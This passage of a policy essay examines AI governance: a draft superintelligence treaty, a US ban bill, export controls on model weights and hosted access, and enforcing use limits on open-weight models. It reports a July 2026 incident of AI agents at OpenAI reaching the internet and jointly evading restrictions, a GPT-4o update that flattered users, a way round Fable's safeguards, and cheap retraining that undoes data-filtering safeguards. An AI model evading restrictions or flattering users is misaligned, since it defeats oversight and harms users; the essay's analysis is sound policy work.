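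The agreement would also gather AI chips in monitored facilities. Outside them, nobody could keep a cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip performs about 5 × 10^14 useful operations a second, such a cluster would reach the approval threshold of 10^22 FLOP in two weeks but would need about four years to reach the ban at 10^24. The chip limit would therefore help considerably to enforce the ban, but a small group could still exceed the approval threshold unnoticed. Locating the chips and checking what they do would also be a large task.

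A compute limit would fail if researchers kept finding ways to build equally capable AI with less compute, so the agreement would also restrict research. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to about two years of ordinary progress. The agreement would ban research that advances general AI towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect. Developers of narrower applications, such as self-driving cars, could continue their work. In the monitored band, inspectors would check that developers used only approved methods.

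Patel and Han's results suggest that a ban aimed mainly at algorithms would leave much of the progress untouched. Drafters would also have to control improvements in training data, and collecting and filtering text is much harder to separate from ordinary work than designing a new training method.

The United States and China would lead an Executive Council, which could admit other states. Parties would restrict exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to countries outside the agreement. They could respond to violations with diplomacy and sanctions, and ultimately with other measures to disrupt a forbidden project. The halt could last for decades, until, for example, researchers had a record of solving alignment problems over several years.

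### The American bill and its "precursor" traits

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a US bill from September 2026, sets its limit mainly by describing the AI it covers. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or that someone can easily modify to do so. The definition also covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

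The bill would permanently ban developing or deploying such systems. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set rules and created a process for reviewing models. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The government would have to seek international agreements with the same aim.

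The ban also covers systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) reports that the text lists six such traits and would prohibit anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system with even one of them. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another concerns bypassing restrictions to break into computers.

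The bill's sponsors explain their urgency by citing a July 2026 incident in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI reached the internet and worked together to get past the company's restrictions (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the incident. No list of prohibited uses would have covered it. Some employees of AI companies support the bill, but Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, thinks it is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

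### Objections and replies

The bill is too broad, which is a serious flaw. Reason points out that, by the sponsors' account, today's models can already automate AI research and hack into computers. If so, the bill would outlaw current frontier models. Because it covers possession, it might also criminalize someone who had downloaded an open-weight model with one of these capabilities. The penalties apply to reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The sponsors present the bill as a ban on superintelligence and a pause on further development rather than a ban on current models, though a supporter could argue that current models are already dangerous enough to ban.

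METR estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks as in an earlier period, mostly because of AI's use in research. It is unclear whether a doubling is enough to "greatly accelerate" research. Better drafting could solve part of the problem. A treaty could replace that phrase with a number and name the body that measures it. It could also replace "could lead to" with a closed list of traits, and set different duties for developers, owners and users.

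The draft treaty is clearer about what it forbids, but it would sacrifice more benefits than its supporters can easily measure. A general model trained above the limit might help to find medicines or repair software as well as do harm. Scher and colleagues reply that people would keep existing models and many specialised applications, and that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction would justify the loss. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38 per cent of the AI researchers who responded gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperforms humans at everything. That share is alarming, but it does not show agreement that a long halt would be worth the lost benefits. Governments that think the danger is smaller might accept only a shorter halt or a higher limit.

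Scher and colleagues argue that governments must stop development before anyone trains a model that can automate much of AI research. After that, they argue, controlling training would not be enough, because existing models could help discover more efficient algorithms, and governments would also have to control how people run them. METR's estimate suggests that models have already begun to help in this way. This strengthens the case for acting quickly, but a treaty that doesn't restrict how existing models are run now looks less adequate than it did in 2025.

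Leading states could also entrench their position. Every party would face the same limit on new training, but American and Chinese companies would keep their existing powerful models, and their governments would lead the body that sets the rules. Scher and colleagues answer that no agreement can work without these two countries, that others could join the Council, and that members could receive security guarantees and access to AI infrastructure. GCSP notes that India and many countries in the Global South care most about who gets access to frontier models. For them, access that the Council could withdraw would be worth much less than a treaty right to it.

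Governments could also misuse the agreement's enforcement system, which would centralise computing and track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence would concentrate power far more, perhaps leaving it held by fewer than ten people, and they propose narrow powers and greater transparency as safeguards. This comparison would persuade only those who expect superintelligence soon. A government that doubts this would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a danger it considers remote, so a treaty would need to limit inspectors' powers as precisely as it limits training.

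## Controlling the export of model weights

Governments that will not limit which models developers train can still limit who receives the weights. Export controls require a licence to send sensitive items abroad, and they combine capability-based and use-based rules. A control list specifies items by technical capability, such as the precision of a machine tool, and a listed item needs a licence for certain destinations regardless of its intended use. A catch-all control applies to unlisted items based on who will use them or for what purpose. For example, an exporter may need no licence for an ordinary pump unless it learns that the buyer runs a nerve-agent plant.

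The United States has tried both list-based and catch-all export controls on AI models. In January 2025 it added model weights to its control list, but it never enforced the rule. In June 2026 it used a catch-all control to restrict two of Anthropic's models, then withdrew the restriction after 18 days.

### What counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main US controls on civilian items with military uses. Its regulations define an export as sending or taking an item out of the country in any way, so emailing a file to Toronto is an export, just like posting a disk there. Sending the item from one foreign country to another can also require a licence.

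A deemed export takes place without anything crossing a border. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. If a model's weights were on the control list, a developer in California might need a licence before letting an engineer on a temporary visa open the file.

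Software and technology that anyone can obtain without restriction generally fall outside the regulations. This exemption for published technology protects free access to information, and it applies to the catch-all controls as well as the list. It is still unclear whether American courts would treat weights as speech. Vagle (2026) argues in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing system for weights should include free-speech protections either way.

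### The 2025 control on weights

The US control list gives each type of item a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration created ECCN 4E091 for the private weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* notes that the entry did not cover open-weight models.

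According to the National Law Review, the rule also exempted any closed model trained with less compute than the most advanced open-weight model, even if it exceeded the 10^26 FLOP threshold. For example, if the leading open-weight model had taken 4 × 10^26 FLOP to train, a company could have exported the weights of a closed model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP without a licence.

A similar allowance applied to models built from open weights. The control covered these only if the extra training took more than 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP or a quarter of the compute used to train the most advanced open-weight model, whichever was higher. If that model had taken 4 × 10^26 FLOP, a company could have added 10^26 FLOP of its own training and still exported the result freely. If it had taken 8 × 10^25 FLOP, the allowance would have been the fixed 2.5 × 10^25.

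This design avoided restricting American companies when foreign buyers could already download something comparable. But it made the US limit depend on which models anyone in the world published, so a Chinese laboratory could have loosened it by releasing a larger model. The design also compared models by compute alone, even though a closed model may be much more capable than an open one trained with the same amount.

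The rule applied US law to some weights produced abroad because their developers had relied on American technology, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. The rule also included a warning that American cloud companies might be helping a foreign company avoid the control if they trained an advanced model for its subsidiary in the United States and then handed over the weights.

On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of the rule, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it, saying the rule would have stifled American innovation. The Bureau of Industry and Security formally rescinded the rule only in November 2026, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which confirms that the government never enforced it. There is therefore no record of how the threshold or its exemptions would have worked.

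### What replaced it

On the day it announced the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS issued guidance on AI training that relied on catch-all controls. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains that supplying advanced chips for training may require a licence if the supplier knows that the resulting model will support weapons of mass destruction or military-intelligence purposes or users. According to Steptoe, another law firm, the guidance concerned China and other countries under US arms embargoes, and its examples also included Americans who perform contracts or services.

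The guidance replaced a test based on the model's size with one based on its future use. This spares harmless projects, but a supplier of computing power may struggle to find out how a model will be used. A customer can train a general-purpose model for an online shop and give it to an intelligence agency a year later.

The November 2026 rule depends less on such predictions. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows the centre will supply a "significant" volume of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other arms-embargoed countries. The requirement applies even if the exporter does not know what models those companies will train. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, so the rule still treats one use differently from the rest.

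The rule controls the means of training models abroad and does not replace the entry for weights trained in the United States. So by December 2026 the US government was relying on catch-all controls, individual orders and voluntary arrangements with developers to restrict model transfers.

### European, Chinese and multilateral rules

The Wassenaar Arrangement, founded in 1996, coordinates export controls on conventional arms and civilian items with military uses. Its 42 members include the United States, Russia and most EU countries, but not China. They agree by consensus on common lists of controlled items and apply them through their own laws. The United States added model weights to its own control list outside this process.

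| System | What its lists cover | When an unlisted item needs a licence |
|---|---|---|
| EU Dual-Use Regulation (2021) | Mostly items agreed in Wassenaar and similar groups, including software and technology | Article 4: authorities tell the exporter of a possible link to weapons of mass destruction, military use in an arms-embargoed country, or parts for illegally exported arms. Article 5: they tell the exporter that surveillance items may serve repression or serious violations of human rights or the law of armed conflict |
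| Chinese law | Dual-use items, and a separate catalogue of technologies | The exporter knows, should know or has notice of a risk to national security and interests, or of use for weapons of mass destruction or terrorism |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Arms and dual-use items, including some tools for breaking into computers | Members have agreed to require one when authorities tell an exporter of a military use in certain arms-embargoed countries |

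A European exporter that knows of a use covered by Article 4 must notify its national authority, which decides whether to require a licence. This gives the exporter a prompt answer in doubtful cases. It also lets 27 national authorities reach different decisions, although the regulation requires them to exchange information.

Article 5 is the only provision in the table aimed at what a government might do to its own population. It applies to items "specially designed" for the covert surveillance of people, so it has the same weakness as the protocol on blinding lasers. A program built to intercept phone messages qualifies, but a general-purpose model that reads and summarises the intercepted messages probably does not. Wassenaar's entry on tools that generate or control intrusion software also refers to special design, so it would be hard to apply to a frontier model that can break into networks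 as one skill among thousands.

China's 2020 Export Control Law treats a Chinese company's supply of controlled items to foreigners as an export, much like the American rule on deemed exports. In August 2020, while the US government was pressing ByteDance to sell the video app TikTok, China added personalised recommendation and some interactive AI technology to its catalogue of restricted technologies. These entries describe what the technology does and set no performance threshold. Despite these entries, China has not stopped its developers from publishing general-purpose models. In June 2026 the Chinese laboratory Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence (Graylin and Rosenwasser, *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, 2026).

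### How a catch-all control works

In the American system, the exporter's knowledge or a government notice triggers the control. Knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable, and a company that deliberately avoids asking still counts as knowing. The government can give notice by privately sending the company an "is informed" letter stating that a particular transaction now needs a licence. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming the buyers it is worried about.

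An exporter that has not received a letter has to look for red flags, signs that a buyer may be hiding the true use or user. In its 2025 guidance on chips, BIS advised companies to check when a customer was founded and who owns it, and to ask the customer to certify that the chips would not go to weapons programmes or military intelligence, according to Wiley's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. A seller of weights could make the same checks. A chip seller could also inspect the buyer's data centre, but a buyer of weights may not have one, because it could run them on rented computers.

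If the exporter cannot resolve a red flag, it must hold the transfer and either abandon it or apply for a licence. BIS can refuse the licence, grant it, or grant it with conditions, such as limits on who may use the item. Transferring a controlled item without a licence can lead to a civil penalty of several hundred thousand dollars or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A wilful violation can lead to a fine of $1 million and 20 years in prison.

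### When is hosted access an export?

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general release and the related Mythos 5 for governments and selected partners. An Amazon researcher found what officials understood to be a way round Fable's safeguards that might help people carry out cyberattacks. Three days after the launch, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter that required a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's foreign employees, could access either model. PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the letter carried a threat of prosecution.

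Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that the technique the company had seen amounted to asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The flaws found this way were minor, and other available models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find them.

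On 26 June Lutnick let a list of "trusted partners" use Mythos 5. Four days later he withdrew the remaining controls, after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to proactively detect and address security risks, according to DW. The head of BIS later told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to (S&P Global 2026).

The weights of both models had stayed on Anthropic's computers, so Commerce had to treat the use of a hosted model as an export. But BIS had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) also cites the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have that power.

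The legal question is whether a user's access "releases" the model's technology. Harvard Law Review's essay finds this a considerable stretch, because the user sends a question and receives an answer without ever seeing the weights. Commerce could reply that a user who collects enough answers can train a copy. But the regulations on deemed exports exclude object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct some of the human-readable source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model should not make access to it a release.

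Commerce also restricted every foreign person by citing a provision on military intelligence that applies to particular countries. A customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, so the court may have nothing to decide.

The legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein has suggested a narrower theory, under which an individual answer could be controlled technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. Instructions for making a part on the control list would then need a licence, but an answer about a marketing email would not. This theory fits the existing definition better than treating the whole model as the export, but the developer would have to judge each answer before sending it. The June letter did not rely on this theory.

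The practical argument for covering hosted access in a treaty is stronger than the legal argument for covering it under current US law. A foreign agency that uses a model to find flaws in a power company's network gets the same help whether or not it holds the weights. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes what crosses the border as access to a capability, not possession of a technology. A treaty could regulate "providing access" as a separate act, with its own exceptions, instead of stretching the meaning of "export". The EU regulation already covers making software or technology "available in electronic form" to people abroad, but it does not settle whether someone who only receives a model's answers has obtained the software.

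### A sale, a subscription and a download

Suppose an American developer has trained a closed model with 3 × 10^26 FLOP, and no published model has used as much compute. The table shows how US controls would treat different ways of supplying it.

| Transfer | Under the unenforced 2025 rule | US position in December 2026 | Where the control lapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale of the weights to a foreign firm | Listed item, so the licence rules apply | Licence if the seller knows of a prohibited use or user, or has notice of one | The buyer hides its purpose, or changes it later |
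| Hosted access by a foreign military contractor | Not covered, because the weights stay put | Disputed; a rule on services by Americans may apply | The contractor's work is not military intelligence, or it uses another company's product |
| Public download | Exempt | Exempt | From the moment of publication |

A developer now needs no licence to sell the weights to a German carmaker with no suspicious connections. The catch-all applies if the buyer is a Chinese company that the developer knows supplies a military-intelligence agency. A Chinese software company that says it wants the model for customer service falls between these cases. The developer can check the company's ownership and ask for a certificate, but if nothing looks wrong, the sale can go ahead. American law may still forbid the company to pass the weights on once it has the file, but the developer cannot reliably find out whether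 it does.

The developer has much more control over the contractor with hosted access, because it can monitor requests and close the account, but the law is weaker for this kind of access. Under the older BIS view, hosted access is not an export. The June letter treated it as one, but the letter applied only to Anthropic, and Lutnick has withdrawn it. The rule on services by Americans might cover the contractor whether or not hosted access counts as an export, but only if the developer knows of a link to certain weapons or to military intelligence in the named countries. A contractor that designs troop carriers may have no such link.

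The contractor may also use the model without being the developer's customer. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that companies that embed a restricted model in internal tools or autonomous agents may need their own compliance controls, because foreign employees or contractors could use the model indirectly through those tools or agents. A control on access would therefore have to bind these companies too. Otherwise, the contractor could subscribe to a product that passes the contractor's questions to the model.

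If the developer publishes the weights instead, none of these checks apply. Neither the list nor the catch-all for unlisted items covers published software, and the developer does not know who downloads the file. The exemption makes some sense because licensing cannot undo the release of weights that are already public. But it means that publication, the least controllable way of transferring a model, is the only one that never needs a licence. To cover it, drafters would have to regulate the decision to publish, before the exemption takes effect.

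### Theft and copying

Export licensing works only when people apply for a licence. It does not stop a thief from sending a model's weights abroad, even though doing so breaks export law and several other laws. Preventing theft requires security duties on whoever stores the weights. The 2025 rule included security conditions for advanced models stored in riskier countries, and the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced models to protect them. A treaty that licensed transfers but set no security standard would mainly restrict lawful buyers.

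Distillation, or training one model on another's answers, is another way to avoid the export licence, because the weights are never exported. Each answer may also be harmless by itself. Anthropic has repeatedly warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek have extracted capabilities from its models by systematically questioning them. A provider can look for accounts that send huge numbers of similar questions, but a patient rival can spread its questions over many accounts and countries. The copy will usually be less capable than the original, and the rival needs its own chips and expertise to train it.

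Fear of copying may have contributed to the June order. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, mentions a report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. The report relied on a single source, and Anthropic said officials had never raised the matter. If copying was the concern, blocking every foreigner was a crude response, since a front company registered in Delaware could have kept querying the model.

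### Do export controls serve safety or rivalry?

Critics argue that governments use these controls to stay ahead of competitors and call this safety. They can cite statements by American officials. Shortly before the 2025 rule appeared, supporters hoped it would encourage "geopolitical swing states" to align their AI policies with the United States, according to CEPA, a research institute in Washington. After lifting the June controls, Lutnick wrote that the government had worked to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). In October Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said that export controls could keep AI laboratories in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). Michael was talking about leverage over American companies, a third purpose besides safety and rivalry with China.

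The design of the June order is better evidence than these remarks. Nationality is a poor measure of danger, because if Fable's safeguards were too weak, an American criminal could exploit them as easily as a foreign one. Yet the order cut off a Canadian hospital and let an anonymous customer in Ohio continue, at least on paper. However, Commerce was using an export law, which gave it no obvious way to restrict Americans. Just Security suggests that the department may have had only one-off directives available, because the government had not adopted broader safety rules. The mismatch between the order and the risk could therefore reflect the lack of a suitable law more than a hidden motive.

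Hoefer asks whether a government restricts a model because it adds to what adversaries can already do, or because it has a sensitive capability at all. The 2025 rule took the first approach by raising its threshold as open models grew. Anthropic's defence in June, that other models could find the same flaws, relied on the same reasoning. The second approach is easier to administer, and Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for it, because waiting for proof that a capability is new may mean acting after it has spread. This approach would also cover nearly every frontier model. A government that applied it only to rivals' customers, or to one company it was already in dispute with, would invite suspicion that safety was not its reason.

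Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that denial fails even as a strategy for staying ahead, because it pushes customers towards Chinese open-weight models. They report that on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, these models' share of use rose from under 2 per cent in late 2024 to about 61 per cent among the top models in 2026. These figures come from one service and mostly reflect choices that customers made before the June order, when price may have mattered more than export law. Graylin and Rosenwasser also treat the release of GLM-5.2 the day after the order as a response to it. Z.ai could not have trained the model overnight, so the order can at most have affected when and how the company promoted GLM-5.2. The order more plausibly damaged trust. Foreign companies learned that a model they depended on could become unavailable in an evening, and even Palantir, an American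 defence contractor, advised customers to consider open-weight models.

The charge of rivalry is weakest for catch-all controls on weapons of mass destruction. The United States, the EU and China all have such controls, and none of them benefits if a private group obtains a nerve agent. The charge is much stronger for the November 2026 rule, which depends on where a company has its headquarters. BIS justified that rule by citing weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation, but a Chinese drug company that wants to train a large model faces the same restriction as an arms maker.

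A treaty clause could build on the part of export control that governments already share: *Each party shall require a licence before anyone under its jurisdiction transfers the weights of a frontier model, or provides access to one, knowing or having been told that the recipient intends a use this agreement prohibits.* The clause would apply to allies and rivals alike and cover hosted access without calling it an export. Each government would still decide its own licences, so it could refuse a rival's companies on weak evidence or approve an ally's without scrutiny. Requiring parties to notify each other of refusals and give reasons would make such bias easier to detect. Wassenaar members already exchange some notices of refusal, but governments would resist revealing the intelligence behind them.

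## Enforcing use restrictions on open-weight models across borders

A developer needs no American export licence to publish a model's weights, and afterwards has almost no control over who uses the model or for what. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists what the developer of a closed model can still do after release: detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards when someone finds a weakness, decide who gets access, and withdraw the model. A developer that publishes the weights gives up these powers permanently. To enforce a ban on some use of the model, a government then has to find the user, who may live in another country.

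*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) recounts that outside testers found that an April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a hosted model, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people download more than 3 million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. Removing the file would make new copies harder to get, but existing copies would still work. Open models also tend to pass through several developers in different countries, each of whom may alter them, so it can be hard to establish who is responsible for a harm.

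### How far behind are open-weight models?

Most of the strongest open-weight models in late 2026 are Chinese, including Kimi K3.1 Pro from Moonshot and GLM-5.3 from Z.ai. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, and Amazon released Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, on 1 December. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan et al., August 2026) concluded that GLM-5.3 and the earlier Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that customers pay closed developers for.

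Estimates of how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones depend on the tests used. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) takes an open model's score on a general index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model matched it. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison for each day from January to May 2026, allowing for uncertainty in the scores. *How far behind are open models*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, separates public benchmarks from private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. AISI tested models' skill at cyberattacks, as did Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

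| Source | What it compares | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General capability | 3 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, 6 for Ergo |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| *How far behind are open models*, 2026 | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 |
| The same | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyberattacks | 4 to 7, down from 6 to 10 in 2025 |
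| Barry, October 2026 | Cyberattacks | 6 to 7 |

The shortest estimates of the gap between open and closed models are probably too low. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more heavily to the public ones. Developers of closed models also keep some of their best models unreleased. The best current estimate is that open models lag by about three months on general public tests, about six months on cyberattacks, and longer on tasks that developers could not prepare for.

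Open models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI estimated that one attempt at a simulated network attack cost $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although the DeepSeek model did not get as far.

### How long a limit on closed models can last

A limit that applies only to closed models is useful for roughly as long as open-weight models lag behind them. Suppose governments respond to AISI's December 2026 test results by restricting hosted access to models that can take over its hardest simulated network. If the lag for cyberattacks stays at four to seven months, an open-weight model will have the same ability by about mid-2027, and the restriction will then protect very little. The date is uncertain because AISI warns that its results do not predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps that closed models made in April 2026.

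Judging by the effort to list Novichok agents, treaty procedures take longer than open models need to catch up with closed ones. If negotiators waited for a dangerous capability to appear before discussing a limit on closed models, open models would probably catch up before they finished. Negotiators would therefore have to agree in advance on what would trigger the limit.

A limit on training could last longer, but only if it also applied to developers of open models. If it stopped American companies while Moonshot and Z.ai continued, the Chinese models would reach the limit within months and then pass it. If China joined, how long the limit lasted would no longer depend on how far Chinese models now lag behind American ones, though cheaper training would still weaken it.

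AISI describes the lag as a period when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers have similar tools without safeguards. But the fixes have to reach users quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, an October 2026 study found that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each, before users had received the update.

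### Safeguards inside the weights

Anyone who runs a model on their own computer can leave out the developer's external filters, so safeguards for open models have to be part of the weights. Most developers train a finished model to refuse harmful requests, but this offers little protection once the weights are public. When AISI tested recent open models on cyberattacks, the safeguards hardly interfered.

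A developer can instead keep dangerous knowledge out of the training data. For *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch. Before training, a program searched the documents for terms associated with biological threats. In one version, it discarded every document that contained at least two of these terms, about 8 per cent of the main training set. In another, a small AI model reviewed some of the flagged documents and restored the harmless ones. The filtering used less than 1 per cent of the computing needed for training.

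The filtered models knew much less about the targeted biology, and O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of other abilities. Filtering also withstood efforts to retrain the knowledge into the models with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as safeguards added after training could resist. But a filtered model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, and none of the defences the researchers tested, alone or combined, resisted every attack.

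Three hundred million tokens is also a small amount of text. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone who already had suitable data could undo the safeguard for less than $100 in computing. They ran a similar experiment on models that predict the properties of proteins, leaving viral proteins out of the training data. Filtering reduced the models' performance on viral proteins, and the effect grew with model size, but reversing it cost only about $80 in computing even for the largest model.

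These figures do not include the data or the expertise. O'Brien and colleagues note that their research dataset, which contains fairly harmless biology, was part of a project that cost more than $200,000. Material on real weapons would probably be harder to assemble. Filtering may therefore stop a novice who wants instructions, but is unlikely to stop a state laboratory with its own biologists and data.

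Casper and colleagues find that filtering works best when developers remove a whole scientific field, but works poorly for general tendencies such as toxic language. They consider it an open question whether filtering can help with hacking, because attackers and defenders use the same knowledge. Removing that knowledge would also make the model less useful to the power company's security tester.

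A treaty could require developers to filter specified biological data before they publish a model, and to show that the safeguard withstands a stated amount of retraining. The retraining test would also give a measurable meaning to phrases like "significant technical modification" in the EU's ban on fake intimate images. These requirements would make misuse harder, but some users could still misuse the model.

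### Licences that restrict use

Developers of open models can write a list of prohibited uses into the licence, as Stanford CRFM's *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) explains. Meta's *Llama 3 Acceptable Use Policy* prohibits military uses, weapons development, malicious code and operating critical infrastructure, and gives an email address for reporting violations. The Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL), which the makers of the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion adopted in 2022, contain similar lists. They also require anyone who passes on the model or an altered version to impose the same restrictions on the next user.

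California law governs Meta's licence for Llama 3.2, which lets the company end the agreement with a user who breaks it. The user must then delete the model. Meta could ask a court to order the deletion or award damages, but it might struggle to prove a financial loss on a model it gave away. Normally only a party to a contract can sue over a breach, so Meta could enforce the licence but a victim of misuse or a foreign government could not.

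The legal basis for such claims is also uncertain. Henderson and Lemley (2025) argue in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that model weights are probably not protected by copyright in the United States, which makes it unclear whether the developer owns anything it can license. A court might then also reject a contract claim, on the ground that a company cannot use state contract law to create something like copyright where federal law provides none. Henderson and Lemley found that developers had suspended some accounts but had never sought damages or a court order to enforce their terms. The developer of an open-weight model cannot enforce its terms by suspending accounts, because users can run the model without one.

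Chinese military researchers' use of Llama 2 shows how little a licence can do to restrict the use of an open-weight model. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024) reports on a June 2024 paper by six researchers from three institutions, two of which are under the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Science. The team had adapted Llama 2, which Meta published in July 2023, into a model called ChatBIT for gathering and processing intelligence. They hoped to extend it to strategic planning and command decisions. Another paper, from a state aircraft maker, described using Llama 2 to train electronic warfare strategies.

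Meta said that any use of its model by the Chinese army was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". A Californian court might have agreed, but the defendants would have been arms of a foreign state, which could have claimed immunity, and only Chinese authorities could have made them delete the model.

The case is better evidence about enforcement than about military danger. The researchers did not report whether anyone had put ChatBIT into service, and they had adapted it with only 100,000 military dialogues, which a Meta executive called "a drop in the ocean". Days after the report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. The ban on military use was Meta's own policy, so Meta could waive it for customers it favoured.

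Many of the strongest open models have licences that do not restrict use. Epoch AI's database lists Kimi K2.6, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all leading Chinese models when they appeared, as having unrestricted licences. Governments could require restrictions, and a US agency suggested in 2024 that officials might approve a model's licence before its developer released the weights. Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to prohibit harmful uses directly, because private terms can also deter honest research and restrict competition. A statute also applies to people who never accepted a licence, and a public prosecutor can enforce it.

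### Making rules and enforcing them abroad

International law distinguishes a state's power to make rules from its power to enforce them. A state can usually apply its law to conduct abroad if it has a recognised connection to that conduct, such as the offender's nationality or harm on its own territory. Germany can therefore make it a crime for someone in another country to defraud people in Germany with an open-weight model. But German police cannot arrest the suspect or seize the suspect's computer there unless the other government consents.

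In the *Lotus* case of 1927, the Permanent Court of International Justice held that Turkey could try a French officer, once he was in Turkey, over a collision between a French and a Turkish ship on the high seas. But it also held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless some rule permits it.

Governments get around this limit by cooperating. Parties to the Council of Europe's 2001 Convention on Cybercrime must make computer intrusion a crime and help each other gather evidence. Article 6 also covers people who intentionally distribute programs "designed or adapted primarily" for such crimes. That wording could cover an open-weight model retrained for computer intrusion, while leaving the general-purpose original lawful. China and Russia have not joined the convention.

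A government may also have a duty to act against harm that starts on its territory. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. The International Court of Justice ruled in the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949 that Albania must have known about the mines and should have warned the ships. More generally, a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of other states. Lawyers call the effort this duty requires "due diligence". France, Germany and the Netherlands consider it binding for cyber operations, but the United States, Britain and Israel have questioned whether it is.

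This duty would probably not require a government to stop a company from publishing a general-purpose model, since most people who download it will use it lawfully. The duty would be much easier to invoke if a government learned that a group in its capital was using the model to attack a neighbour's power company and did nothing. Even then, the government would have to make a reasonable effort to stop the attack, but not guarantee success.

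Due diligence would not have helped with ChatBIT, because no international rule prohibited a state from building an intelligence tool for its own army. A treaty would first have to prohibit the use, and could then specify what the duty requires: *A party that receives credible evidence that someone in its territory is using or supplying an AI system for a use this agreement prohibits shall take all feasible steps to stop the activity and shall preserve the evidence.* Such a clause would spare governments the argument over customary law, but it would bind only the parties and would do little if a party's own security services were responsible.

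### Why developers and users want open weights

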